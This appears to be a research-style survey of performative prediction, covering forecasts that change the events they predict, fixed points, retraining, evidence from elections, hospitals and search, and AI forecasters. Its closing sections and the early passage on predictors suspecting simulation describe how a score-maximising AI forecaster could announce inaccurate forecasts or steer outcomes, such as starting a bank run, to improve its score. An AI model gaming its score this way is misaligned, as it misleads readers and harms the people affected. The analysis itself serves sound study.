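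More careful prompts can't reliably remove a predictor's suspicion that its data come from a simulation. By Bayes' rule, data reduce the odds of a simulation only if they are less likely in a simulation than in the ordinary world. A simulation that copies ordinary history is equally likely to produce ordinary data, so those data leave the odds unchanged. Describing a world where nobody can build AI could help if the concern were a malign AI author, but it doesn't help with simulators, because they are outside the world that the prompt describes.

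### Predicting one physical camera

As a remedy, Hubinger and colleagues hope training will produce a world model with a fixed physical camera, rather than a predictor that infers its camera from the data, as the general inductor does. Given a year of readings from a thermometer in Oslo, the inferring predictor would forecast what comes next in any sequence that began this way, including a simulated one, whereas the physical predictor would forecast what that thermometer will show. Even if its world model implied that thousands of simulated copies existed, the physical predictor could leave them out of its forecast, because none of them is the device it predicts.

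Training doesn't clearly favour the physical camera, since both predictors would have the same loss on the original readings. The right camera is also hard to specify, because a description like "the thermometer on the observatory roof in Oslo" fits the simulated thermometer too. The predictor would need some way to exclude simulated copies.

Inferring the source of the data also causes more ordinary problems. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model given an improbable text may infer that the text is a prompt, and predict how a person would extend the prompt instead of answering it. A model that identifies its own earlier output may predict that the text will continue with whatever it outputs next, so almost any continuation would be correct. Developers have a commercial reason to fix both faults, because a model with either is nearly useless. But a model that gives weight to the possibility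 of a simulation only on rare prompts might work well enough that nobody notices.

To see how a GPT-3.5 model identifies the source of text, Hubinger and colleagues also informally asked it whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even when nothing else in the text indicated the year. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The model seems to have distinguished dates its data could include from dates it couldn't, but not consistently. The test gives little evidence about anthropic capture itself, because the model had been further trained as an assistant and none of the questions were about simulations.

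## When publishing a forecast changes the event: self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

When depositors react to a published forecast of their bank's chance of failure, that chance depends partly on the forecast itself. Better data on the bank's accounts therefore can't fully solve the forecaster's problem.

The response function f gives the probability, f(p), that an event has once someone publishes the forecast p. For tomorrow's rain, f is constant, because the chance stays at, say, 70% whatever anyone announces. For the invented bank whose depositors panic at any forecast of 25% or more, f(p) is 20% below that threshold and 95% at or above it.

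A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is still accurate after people read it and react. The hypothetical bank has two fixed points, 20% and 95%.

### True forecasts and self-fulfilling ones

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) coined the term for a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He illustrates it with a story about the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Worried depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms more depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank is ruined. Merton contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. In a footnote he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen.

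Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop this requirement and ask whether people's use of the prediction brought about the outcome. Suppose a teacher hears that a pupil will do well and sets her harder exercises, and she does well because of them. The prediction is self-fulfilling even if, without it, she would have found another motivation and done just as well. King and Mertens compare this to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started one, since the bonfire still caused the fire. But if the pupil's work is excellent by any standard and the teacher's raised expectations don't affect her marks, the prediction is true but not self-fulfilling.

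A fixed point need not be self-fulfilling either. A 70% forecast of rain is a fixed point, but it doesn't affect the rain. To find out whether a forecast made itself accurate, we have to compare f(p) with the probability the event would have had without any forecast. For the first hypothetical bank, that probability was 30%, so both accurate forecasts make themselves accurate, one by calming depositors and the other by frightening them.

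Sometimes a forecast changes only how people measure the event. King and Mertens discuss software that predicts which areas will have high crime, so that police can send more patrols there. If the prediction concerns recorded crime, the extra officers may confirm it by recording more crimes, even if nobody in the area behaves differently. If someone measured crime independently of the patrols, and the patrols deterred offenders, the same prediction would be self-defeating. The response function can therefore slope up or down depending on what the forecast is about.

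Self-fulfilling predictions are hard to correct because their outcomes seem to confirm them. Merton called this a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the bank's ruin as proof that he was right from the start. King and Mertens describe doctors who predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and therefore withdraw life support. The patient dies, as predicted, and nobody finds out if the prognosis was wrong, even though everyone involved understood that it would guide the decision about treatment.

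Seeing what happens when people act on a different belief can expose the error. Merton gives the example of American trade unions that excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of these workers with few other jobs, so some took strikers' jobs, and union members felt vindicated. In industries where unions began to admit Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. The unions that excluded Black workers had seen only the value of the response function f at their own belief, and mistook it for a fact that did not depend on what they believed.

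### Why an accurate public forecast usually exists

Merton's work raised the question of whether social scientists could ever publish correct predictions about people who would react to the predictions. Two 1954 studies concluded that in principle they could. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considered the market price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon considered the effect of polls on elections. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) restates both results.

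In an invented example of the kind of market Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind, an economist privately expects wheat to sell for £240 a tonne. If she publishes this figure, farmers plant more wheat and the price falls to £180. If the price after a published forecast of P pounds is always 300 − P/2, she can allow for the farmers' reaction by publishing £200, and the price will then be exactly £200.

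The proof that such a number exists is short when the forecast is a single probability. The gap f(p) − p can't be negative when p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive when p = 1, because no probability is above 1. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the gap is continuous too, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. Both 1954 studies used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts that spread probability over many outcomes.

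If f has a jump, there may be no fixed point. Suppose a government promises to rescue a bank whenever the published chance of failure is at least 50%. The chance of failure is 10% with a rescue and 90% without one. Every forecast below 50% is then too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no accurate forecast exists. But in the example of the first invented bank, f has a jump at 25% and still has two fixed points.

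Continuity also doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is usable in practice. Suppose the government becomes gradually more likely to step in as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%, so that f falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.1 over that range. Now 50% is an accurate forecast. But if the forecaster misjudges the reaction slightly and publishes 49.5%, the chance of failure will be 70%.

Grunberg and Modigliani seem too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulty in social prediction was making correct private predictions. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster may never find the right number to publish, because that requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not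 exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating prediction.

Palacio-Vera's model has two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if forecasters don't know how far people believe them. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one is not, because believing the forecast produces the outcome.

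In simple cases, f slopes down for self-defeating predictions and up for self-fulfilling ones. If drivers stay away when heavy traffic is forecast, f slopes down, and a continuous curve that slopes down can have only one fixed point. If depositors react to alarming forecasts by withdrawing money, f slopes up and may have several fixed points.

### A bank with three accurate forecasts

Consider another invented bank, whose depositors react gradually. For any forecast up to 20%, they stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%. As the forecast rises from 20% to 80%, the chance of failure rises in a straight line to 99%, where it remains for any higher forecast:

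- f(p) = 0.05 for p up to 0.2
- f(p) = 0.05 + (0.94/0.6)(p − 0.2) for p between 0.2 and 0.8
- f(p) = 0.99 for p of 0.8 or more

The flat parts contain the fixed points 0.05 and 0.99. On the sloping part, solving f(p) = p gives p ≈ 0.465. So three forecasts are accurate: 5%, about 46% and 99%.

To see which of them repeated forecasting would reach, suppose the forecaster covers many groups of identical banks, one after another. For each group, the forecaster announces the failure rate that followed the previous announcement. The table shows two such series of forecasts.

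| Announcement | Starting at 45% | Starting at 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 48% |
| 2 | 44% | 49% |
| 3 | 43% | 50% |
| 4 | 41% | 52% |
| 5 | 38% | 56% |
| 6 | 33% | 61% |
| 7 | 25% | 69% |
| 8 | 12% | 82% |
| 9 | 5% | 99% |

The middle fixed point is unstable. The slope of f there is 0.94/0.6, or about 1.57, so each new announcement is about 1.57 times as far from the fixed point as the last one. The other two are stable because f is flat around them, so a small error disappears in the next round. In general, a fixed point is stable if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1, and unstable if the slope is below −1 or above 1.

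The forecaster in the table only corrects past errors, and the early errors are only about a percentage point. Yet a difference of three percentage points in the first announced forecast determines whether almost all the later banks survive or almost all of them fail. Once the forecasts have settled, they are accurate in either case. About 50 of every 1,000 banks with a 5% forecast will fail, as will about 990 of every 1,000 with a 99% forecast. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the outcome in which most banks survive, though the Brier score would be better for the 99% forecast because its outcome is more certain.

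The same pattern can occur when f is curved. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. Their f is a smooth curve with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The slopes at these points are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so the middle one is again unstable because its slope is above 1. A continuous response function always has a tipping point like this between two stable fixed points.

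Repeatedly correcting a self-defeating forecast can overshoot. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge is 0.9 − 0.8p after a forecast of p. A forecast of 90% keeps so many drivers away that the chance falls to 18%. The next forecast is 18%, which brings drivers back and raises the chance to 76%. The forecasts continue with 76%, 30% and 66%, and slowly settle at 50%. If drivers reacted so strongly that the slope near the fixed point were steeper than −1, the forecasts would swing further and further away from it.

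### How bad an accurate forecast can be

In *Predicting perverse donors* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argued that a published forecast can be accurate and still lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome. In his example, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the charity to predict the donation. The donor then gives £1 less than the prediction, with a minimum of zero. The only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead gave £1 more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction would be £2,000,000.

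The outcome doesn't depend on the amount of the original cheque or on whether the donor subtracts a pound or a penny. If the donor could also fine the charity, the accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine. Tolerating small errors doesn't help, because if a prediction may be wrong by a pound, every amount from nothing to £2,000,000 is acceptable.

This example depends on a donor who follows the prediction pound for pound. Suppose instead that the donor starts at the original £1,000,000, moves 90% of the way to the prediction, and then subtracts £1. The accurate prediction is now £999,990, only £10 below the original cheque. If the donor moved 99% of the way, the accurate prediction would be £100 below it. So a small perverse adjustment can have an enormous effect only when people follow forecasts almost completely.

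Armstrong agrees that real donors don't behave this way. He thinks that the events predictions do decide, especially in politics, could usually have gone either way already. He is more worried about predictions that suggest a new course of action. For example, suppose a company worth a million dollars makes a profit of $100,000 a year, and its owner asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI predicts zero, the owner may conclude that a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the prediction accurate. If the AI predicts ten million, the owner may search for the one risky project that could earn that much, put all the company's money into it, and succeed.

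This version of the argument is stronger because it assumes only a reader who trusts the forecaster and tries to work out the reason for a surprising number, rather than an odd character who copies the forecast. But the prediction of ten million is accurate only if the project can earn that much once it has the money. A forecast can lead people to something that was already possible, but it can't make every number come true, so how bad an accurate forecast can be depends on what its readers are able to do.

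Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless treat fixed points as their standard of honest forecasting, because a reader can't rely on a forecast that its own publication makes false. They acknowledge that people also care about which fixed point they get. They suggest that if a model reliably reported fixed points, people could try to use it only where there is a single fixed point and that one is desirable. To do this, people would need to know a good deal about f before asking for the forecast.

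### Retraining on outcomes the model has influenced

Companies often retrain a predictive model when new data no longer fit it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the model itself has changed the data. In one example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default on a loan and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then trains a new model on the results, the new model learns from defaults that the old one helped to cause.

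They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data this model produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when the model outputs a single probability and the loss comes from a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable models are those that announce a fixed point. An optimal model in this setting announces the score-maximising forecast.

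Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the coin has a 60% chance of heads if the forecast is 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by a fifth of a point. A model that ignores its influence forecasts 60%, which raises the true chance to 62%. Retraining moves the forecast to 62%, then 62.4%, and soon to about 62.5%, the stable forecast, which matches the true chance it produces. The forecast with the lowest expected Brier penalty is about 66.7%, but it produces a true chance of only 63.3%, so it is inaccurate. Its expected penalty is only slightly lower, at 0.2333 compared with 0.2344 for the stable forecast.

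Their main theorem gives conditions under which retraining settles down. Let ε measure how far the data can shift when the parameters change by a given amount. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and let β limit how fast its gradient can change. If

ε < γ/β,

then repeated retraining approaches a single stable model, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. For a single probability with Brier's penalty, γ and β both equal 2, and ε is the steepest slope of f. The condition then requires the slope to stay between −1 and 1 with some margin. The coin satisfies it, with a slope of 0.2. The gradually reacting bank, with a slope of 1.57, does not, and retraining there can end at either of two stable forecasts.

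Without the condition, retraining may also never settle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast of at least ½ makes the event impossible and a lower one makes it certain, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. No forecast is stable, but the optimal forecast is ½, even though it is always off by ½.

Under suitable assumptions about the loss, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so the two nearly coincide when a model has little influence. When the influence is larger, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for finding the optimum directly. But a lower loss may not be worth having when, as with the coin, the model achieves it by announcing a wrong probability.

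Neural networks don't generally satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because their loss is not a bowl-shaped function of their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines stability in terms of a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This definition fits the bank example better, since depositors react to the published number, and two networks that publish the same number have the same effect on them.

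Retraining partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection that a forecaster would have to know the whole response function, f. It doesn't require knowing f, because each round shows the value of f at the last forecast. But each value comes from real outcomes. In the series that starts at 48%, about half the banks in the first group fail, and by the ninth announcement, when the forecasts have become accurate, 99% of the banks fail.

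## Evidence that published predictions change outcomes

To measure a real response function, researchers have to change a forecast, or who sees it, and keep everything else about the event the same. This is much easier in an online game than in an election or a hospital, so the cleanest evidence comes from low-stakes situations.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Many American news sites now publish a candidate's chance of winning as well as the expected share of the vote. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested whether these probabilities discourage people from voting. In their first experiment, 4,151 people read about an invented Senate race. Some saw a projected vote share for the candidate who shared their views, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, and some saw both. A projected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who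 saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the chance of winning expected 64.6%. The probability made the race look much less close, but about 93% of people in every group said they would vote.

Saying so costs nothing, so the second experiment charged people to vote. Each of 1,171 people received $15 and played five rounds of a game. In each round they joined a team, saw its forecast vote share and chance of winning, and could pay $1 to vote for it. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. The program chose the forecasts at random, so they held no information about the contest. Voting was 3.4 percentage points lower when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points away from 50% than when it was even, and 6.9 points lower when it was 40 points away (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). Westwood and colleagues detected no effect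 of the forecast vote share.

Whether lower turnout makes a forecast self-defeating depends on who stays at home. Suppose 510 citizens support candidate A, 490 support B, and 60% of each group would normally vote, so A would win 306 votes to 294. If a forecast strongly favouring A lowers turnout by 6.9 percentage points in both groups, A still wins, 271 to 260. If it lowers turnout only among A's supporters, by the same amount, A loses 294 to 271.

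In the game, likely winners and likely losers reacted about equally, which fits the first case. Westwood and colleagues suspect that the 2016 presidential election was closer to the second. The websites with probabilistic forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences, and in the first experiment the probabilities raised people's certainty most when their own candidate was ahead. This evidence is indirect, and the direction of the influence in real elections is unclear. Westwood and colleagues accept in their *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* that they can't say whether forecasts decided the 2016 result.

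A reply under the blog post *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) argues that polls can affect voters in many ways in a primary with several similar candidates, but much less in a general election between two parties. A commenter there also found a machine-learning paper that cited the turnout study for the unqualified claim that election forecasts affect turnout, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a game with $1 votes.

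Some evidence comes from real elections, though it concerns polls rather than probabilities. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had been released. An exit poll nearly reveals the result, so a forecast published weeks earlier should have a smaller effect. They also cite field experiments in which campaigners told people that a race was close. Turnout rose among people reached by telephone, but postcards had no detectable effect, perhaps because many people never read them.

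### Predictions about the reader's own choice

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment in which people changed their behaviour without seeing any forecast. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. But a person who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may leave the first box, expecting to find $3 in the second.

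The AI was fake and predicted nothing, but participants' beliefs about it still affected their choices. In a first study of 200 people, 41% gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had determined the box's contents. In a second study of 601 people, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% without it. In written scenarios about matters such as a job interview, predictions by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by an AI.

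None of this shows a forecast making itself come true, because there was no forecast. A fourth study came closer. Its 201 participants played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted two boxes for some participants and one box for the others. Although the predictions never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from the participants who were always predicted to take both boxes.

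Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. The comparison seems right, but the payoffs alone could explain the result. The second box was always empty for these participants, so anyone who took only that box earned nothing and had a good reason to switch. The prediction worked by setting the reward, as a credit score does when a bank uses it to set an interest rate. An ordinary published forecast does not set its readers' rewards in this way.

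### Accurate prognoses that harm patients

Doctors sometimes use a patient's predicted outcome to decide on treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can harm patients even when the predictions are accurate. Its main example, illustrated below with invented numbers, concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer.

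A hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has always given all such patients radiotherapy. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with more than a 50% chance of surviving for six months. It trains a model on its records to estimate that chance.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
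| Survival with radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Survival without radiotherapy | 60% | 20% |
| Model's forecast | 60% | 40% |
| Treatment under the new policy | Yes | No |
| Survival under the new policy | 60% | 20% |

The forecasts match the hospital's records exactly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, which the hospital now withholds from the patients who would benefit and gives to those who gain nothing from it. Within six months, 20 more patients die than before.

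Hospitals often judge such a model by how well it ranks patients. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so a hospital that watched only this number would think the model had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the old policy treated either everyone or no one. If doctors treat the patients with the better forecasts, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of a good outcome, the AUC can't fall. The new policy does harm if it withdraws treatment from a group that the treatment helps. The radiotherapy example meets both conditions.

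This result shows what can happen, based on proofs and simulations without data on real patients. The simulations produced harmful cases without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Doctors do use forecasts in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to help avoid over-treating patients with a poor prognosis.

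The paper's definition of "self-fulfilling" is looser than a fixed point, since it requires only that the AUC doesn't fall. The 40% forecast for fast-growing tumours is wrong after deployment, because only 20% of those patients survive. A calibration check would reveal this error. But if the hospital then retrains the model on the new records, the new model forecasts 20%, the hospital still withholds treatment, and 20% survive. The forecast is now a fixed point and passes both the AUC and calibration checks, while patients with fast-growing tumours continue to die. The retrained model keeps the harmful policy in place, which agrees with another result in the paper, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing.

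A helpful forecast can appear less accurate after deployment. Suppose a model gives one group of patients a 20% risk of a heart attack and an equally large group a 5% risk, and doctors give the first group a drug that lowers their risk to 8%. The drug prevents many of the predicted heart attacks, as intended, but this also lowers the model's AUC from 0.67 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might stop using it.

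### Search rankings and school warnings

A search engine that puts a page first draws attention to it, so a ranking based on expected clicks can help produce those clicks. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how far a search engine can steer its users. The researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged people's search results and recorded their clicks. The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and they analysed tens of thousands of clicks. Because the order was random, they could separate the effect of a page's position from that of its quality.

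*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) calls the ability to steer traffic performative power. It proves that, under certain assumptions, this power is at least as large as the effect of a result's position on clicks. One assumption is that changing one user's results doesn't affect other users.

The influence of position on clicks would make a search engine's rankings self-fulfilling if the engine were trained on those clicks. If the higher of two equally good pages got 30 clicks and the lower got 15, purely because of their positions, a model trained on those clicks would score the higher page as twice as attractive and keep it on top. Randomising the order can show that position matters, but researchers would also have to follow the retraining to show that a particular engine was reinforcing its own rankings in this way.

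At the other extreme, a prediction can have little influence because people don't know what to do with it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the pupil's risk of dropping out, and gave schools the resulting scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no guidance on how to respond to a high score and kept no systematic record of what they did. Because a score can't change a pupil's prospects unless somebody treats the pupil differently, there is little reason to expect a large effect in either direction. Without records of what teachers did, it is also hard to connect any change in dropout rates to the scores.

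Warnings can prevent the outcomes they predict when schools act on them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems reduce chronic absence and course failure.

### How good AI forecasters are, and who uses them

The influence of AI forecasts will depend partly on whether people have good reason to trust them. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that humans still forecast better than AI, and projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on his system. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in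 the world, and that the cup covers only four months.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and plans to collect new ones this autumn.

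Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market's price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price by 11 August. The 527 include the superforecasters, so the result doesn't show that AI is worse than people. It matters for influence because a forecast that mostly repeats a public price gives its readers little new to react to.

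Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to a founder of the forecasting company Preseen in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Another company, Mantic, forecasts regulation for a large American firm and has worked for the British government. Some developers also trade on the forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The public can read AI forecasts too. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts from three companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. The audience is likely to grow, because a forecast from FutureSearch, one of the three, takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars, while one from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

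There appears to be no published study of whether these systems have changed the events they forecast. The closest substitute is a guess by Toby Shevlane, a founder of Mantic, who told Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasting probably already has "a small impact" on financial markets because customers use it when they trade. Trades based on a forecast can move a price, but for most questions a price change doesn't by itself change the outcome. If an AI's bets raise the market's probability of a new law, the law becomes more likely only if legislators or lobbyists react to the price.

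Skill at ordinary questions may not help a forecaster account for its own influence. To do that, it has to estimate what would happen if it published one number instead of another, which is a causal question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. It adds that no studies show how well they answer causal questions.

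### Why influence is hard to detect

A forecaster's record of accuracy can't show whether the forecasts influenced events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 companies an 80% chance of going bankrupt within a year, and 80 of them do. All 80 might have failed anyway, or 40 of them might have failed only because the forecast frightened lenders away. The forecaster gets the same score either way. Naito and Shirado add that people who see only an AI's accuracy rising may conclude that it is good at predicting and trust it more, which could give its next forecasts more influence.

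An accidental error in a forecast can help test whether forecasts change outcomes, because it changes the published number for reasons unrelated to the event. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on American government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. This is not a clean test, though, because traders could have misread the same partial counts on their own.

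The best test is to publish forecasts for a random selection of similar events and withhold them for the rest. If publication raised the probability of an event only from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,560 events with a published forecast and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. National elections are hard to test this way because each happens only once and voters can read a dozen other forecasts. The test may also become harder for AI forecasters over time, because if several companies sell similar forecasts of the same events, withholding one company's forecast will make little difference to what people believe.

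### Responsibility for a forecast's effects

Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers have new responsibilities when a system's predictions influence what happens. They criticize researchers in algorithmic fairness for concentrating on bias and discrimination and paying little attention to this problem. The two problems can overlap. If a hospital has always given one group worse care, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for that group, and doctors may then withhold treatment because of the prediction.

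The medical example suggests that some of the responsibility might fall on developers, who could have asked which patients radiotherapy helped before anyone used the model to allocate it. The model's survival forecasts, however accurate, didn't contain that information. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore warn developers against training such models without considering how doctors treated the patients in the records, and against taking accuracy as proof that a model does good.

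Deployers are in a better position to find out what happens after a forecast is issued. A hospital or school authority can record who saw the forecast and what they did about it, which Wisconsin did not do, and can compare outcomes with and without the forecast. This is harder for a company that sells forecasts to hedge funds, because only the funds know how they traded. A regulator might have to require both the company and the funds to share their records before anyone could measure the effect.

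Even with better records, the deployer would still have to choose which forecast to publish when more than one would be accurate, as with the invented banks. In that example, the choice also determines what happens to the depositors, and the deployer should be able to justify it to them.

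## Why accuracy scores can reward inaccurate or steering forecasts

A forecaster that can influence an event can improve its score by matching the event more closely or by making the event easier to match. If a deployer rewards the forecaster only for accuracy, the scoring rule determines which of several accurate forecasts scores best, and an inaccurate forecast may even score better than all of them.

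Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the event has probability q. Without influence, q stays the same whatever the forecaster announces, and under a strictly proper rule the best choice is p = q. With influence, q becomes f(p), so a forecaster who knows f and wants the best score maximises S(p, f(p)). (Whether training would produce such a forecaster is a separate question.) Under Brier's rule, this means minimising the expected penalty

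(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits a forecast's penalty into two terms. The first measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first term, but a forecaster who can influence the event can reduce both.

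### An inaccurate forecast with the best score

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a town's petrol stations will run dry this weekend. If it announces 0%, the chance is 20%. Each extra percentage point in the forecast sends more drivers to fill their tanks and raises the chance by half a point, so a forecast of p makes the chance f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is 40%.

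| Forecast | Chance of a shortage after publication | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The algebra gives the same pattern for every forecast:

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

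The forecast with the best score is therefore 0%, even though the petrol then runs out one weekend in five. Compared with the honest forecast, it adds 0.04 of inaccuracy but removes 0.08 of unpredictability.

In this town, the false forecast happens to help drivers, because it halves the risk of a shortage. In a town with more nervous drivers, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is 60% and the expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1p. That penalty is lowest at a forecast of 100%, which raises the chance of a shortage to 80%.

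Log loss favors a different forecast, because its penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of 0%. In the first town, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss is about 18%, and the true chance is then about 29%. Its expected loss is 0.638, compared with 0.673 for the honest forecast. So log loss, which developers use to train language models, reduces the error here but doesn't remove it.

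Readers could discover both errors by keeping records. If shortages follow 20 of every 100 forecasts of 0%, the forecaster is plainly not calibrated.

### The best score among accurate forecasts

Records would not help at the bank whose depositors react gradually, because forecasts of 5%, about 46% and 99% would each be accurate if announced. The inaccuracy term is zero for all three, so the expected Brier penalty reflects only the remaining unpredictability: 0.0475 for 5%, 0.249 for 46% and 0.0099 for 99%. A forecaster who wants the best score will announce 99% and start the run. Compared with announcing 5%, this lowers the expected penalty by less than 0.04 per bank, while 94 more banks in every 100 fail. The penalty doesn't measure the harm to depositors, so even a tiny gain in predictability can determine which forecast scores best.

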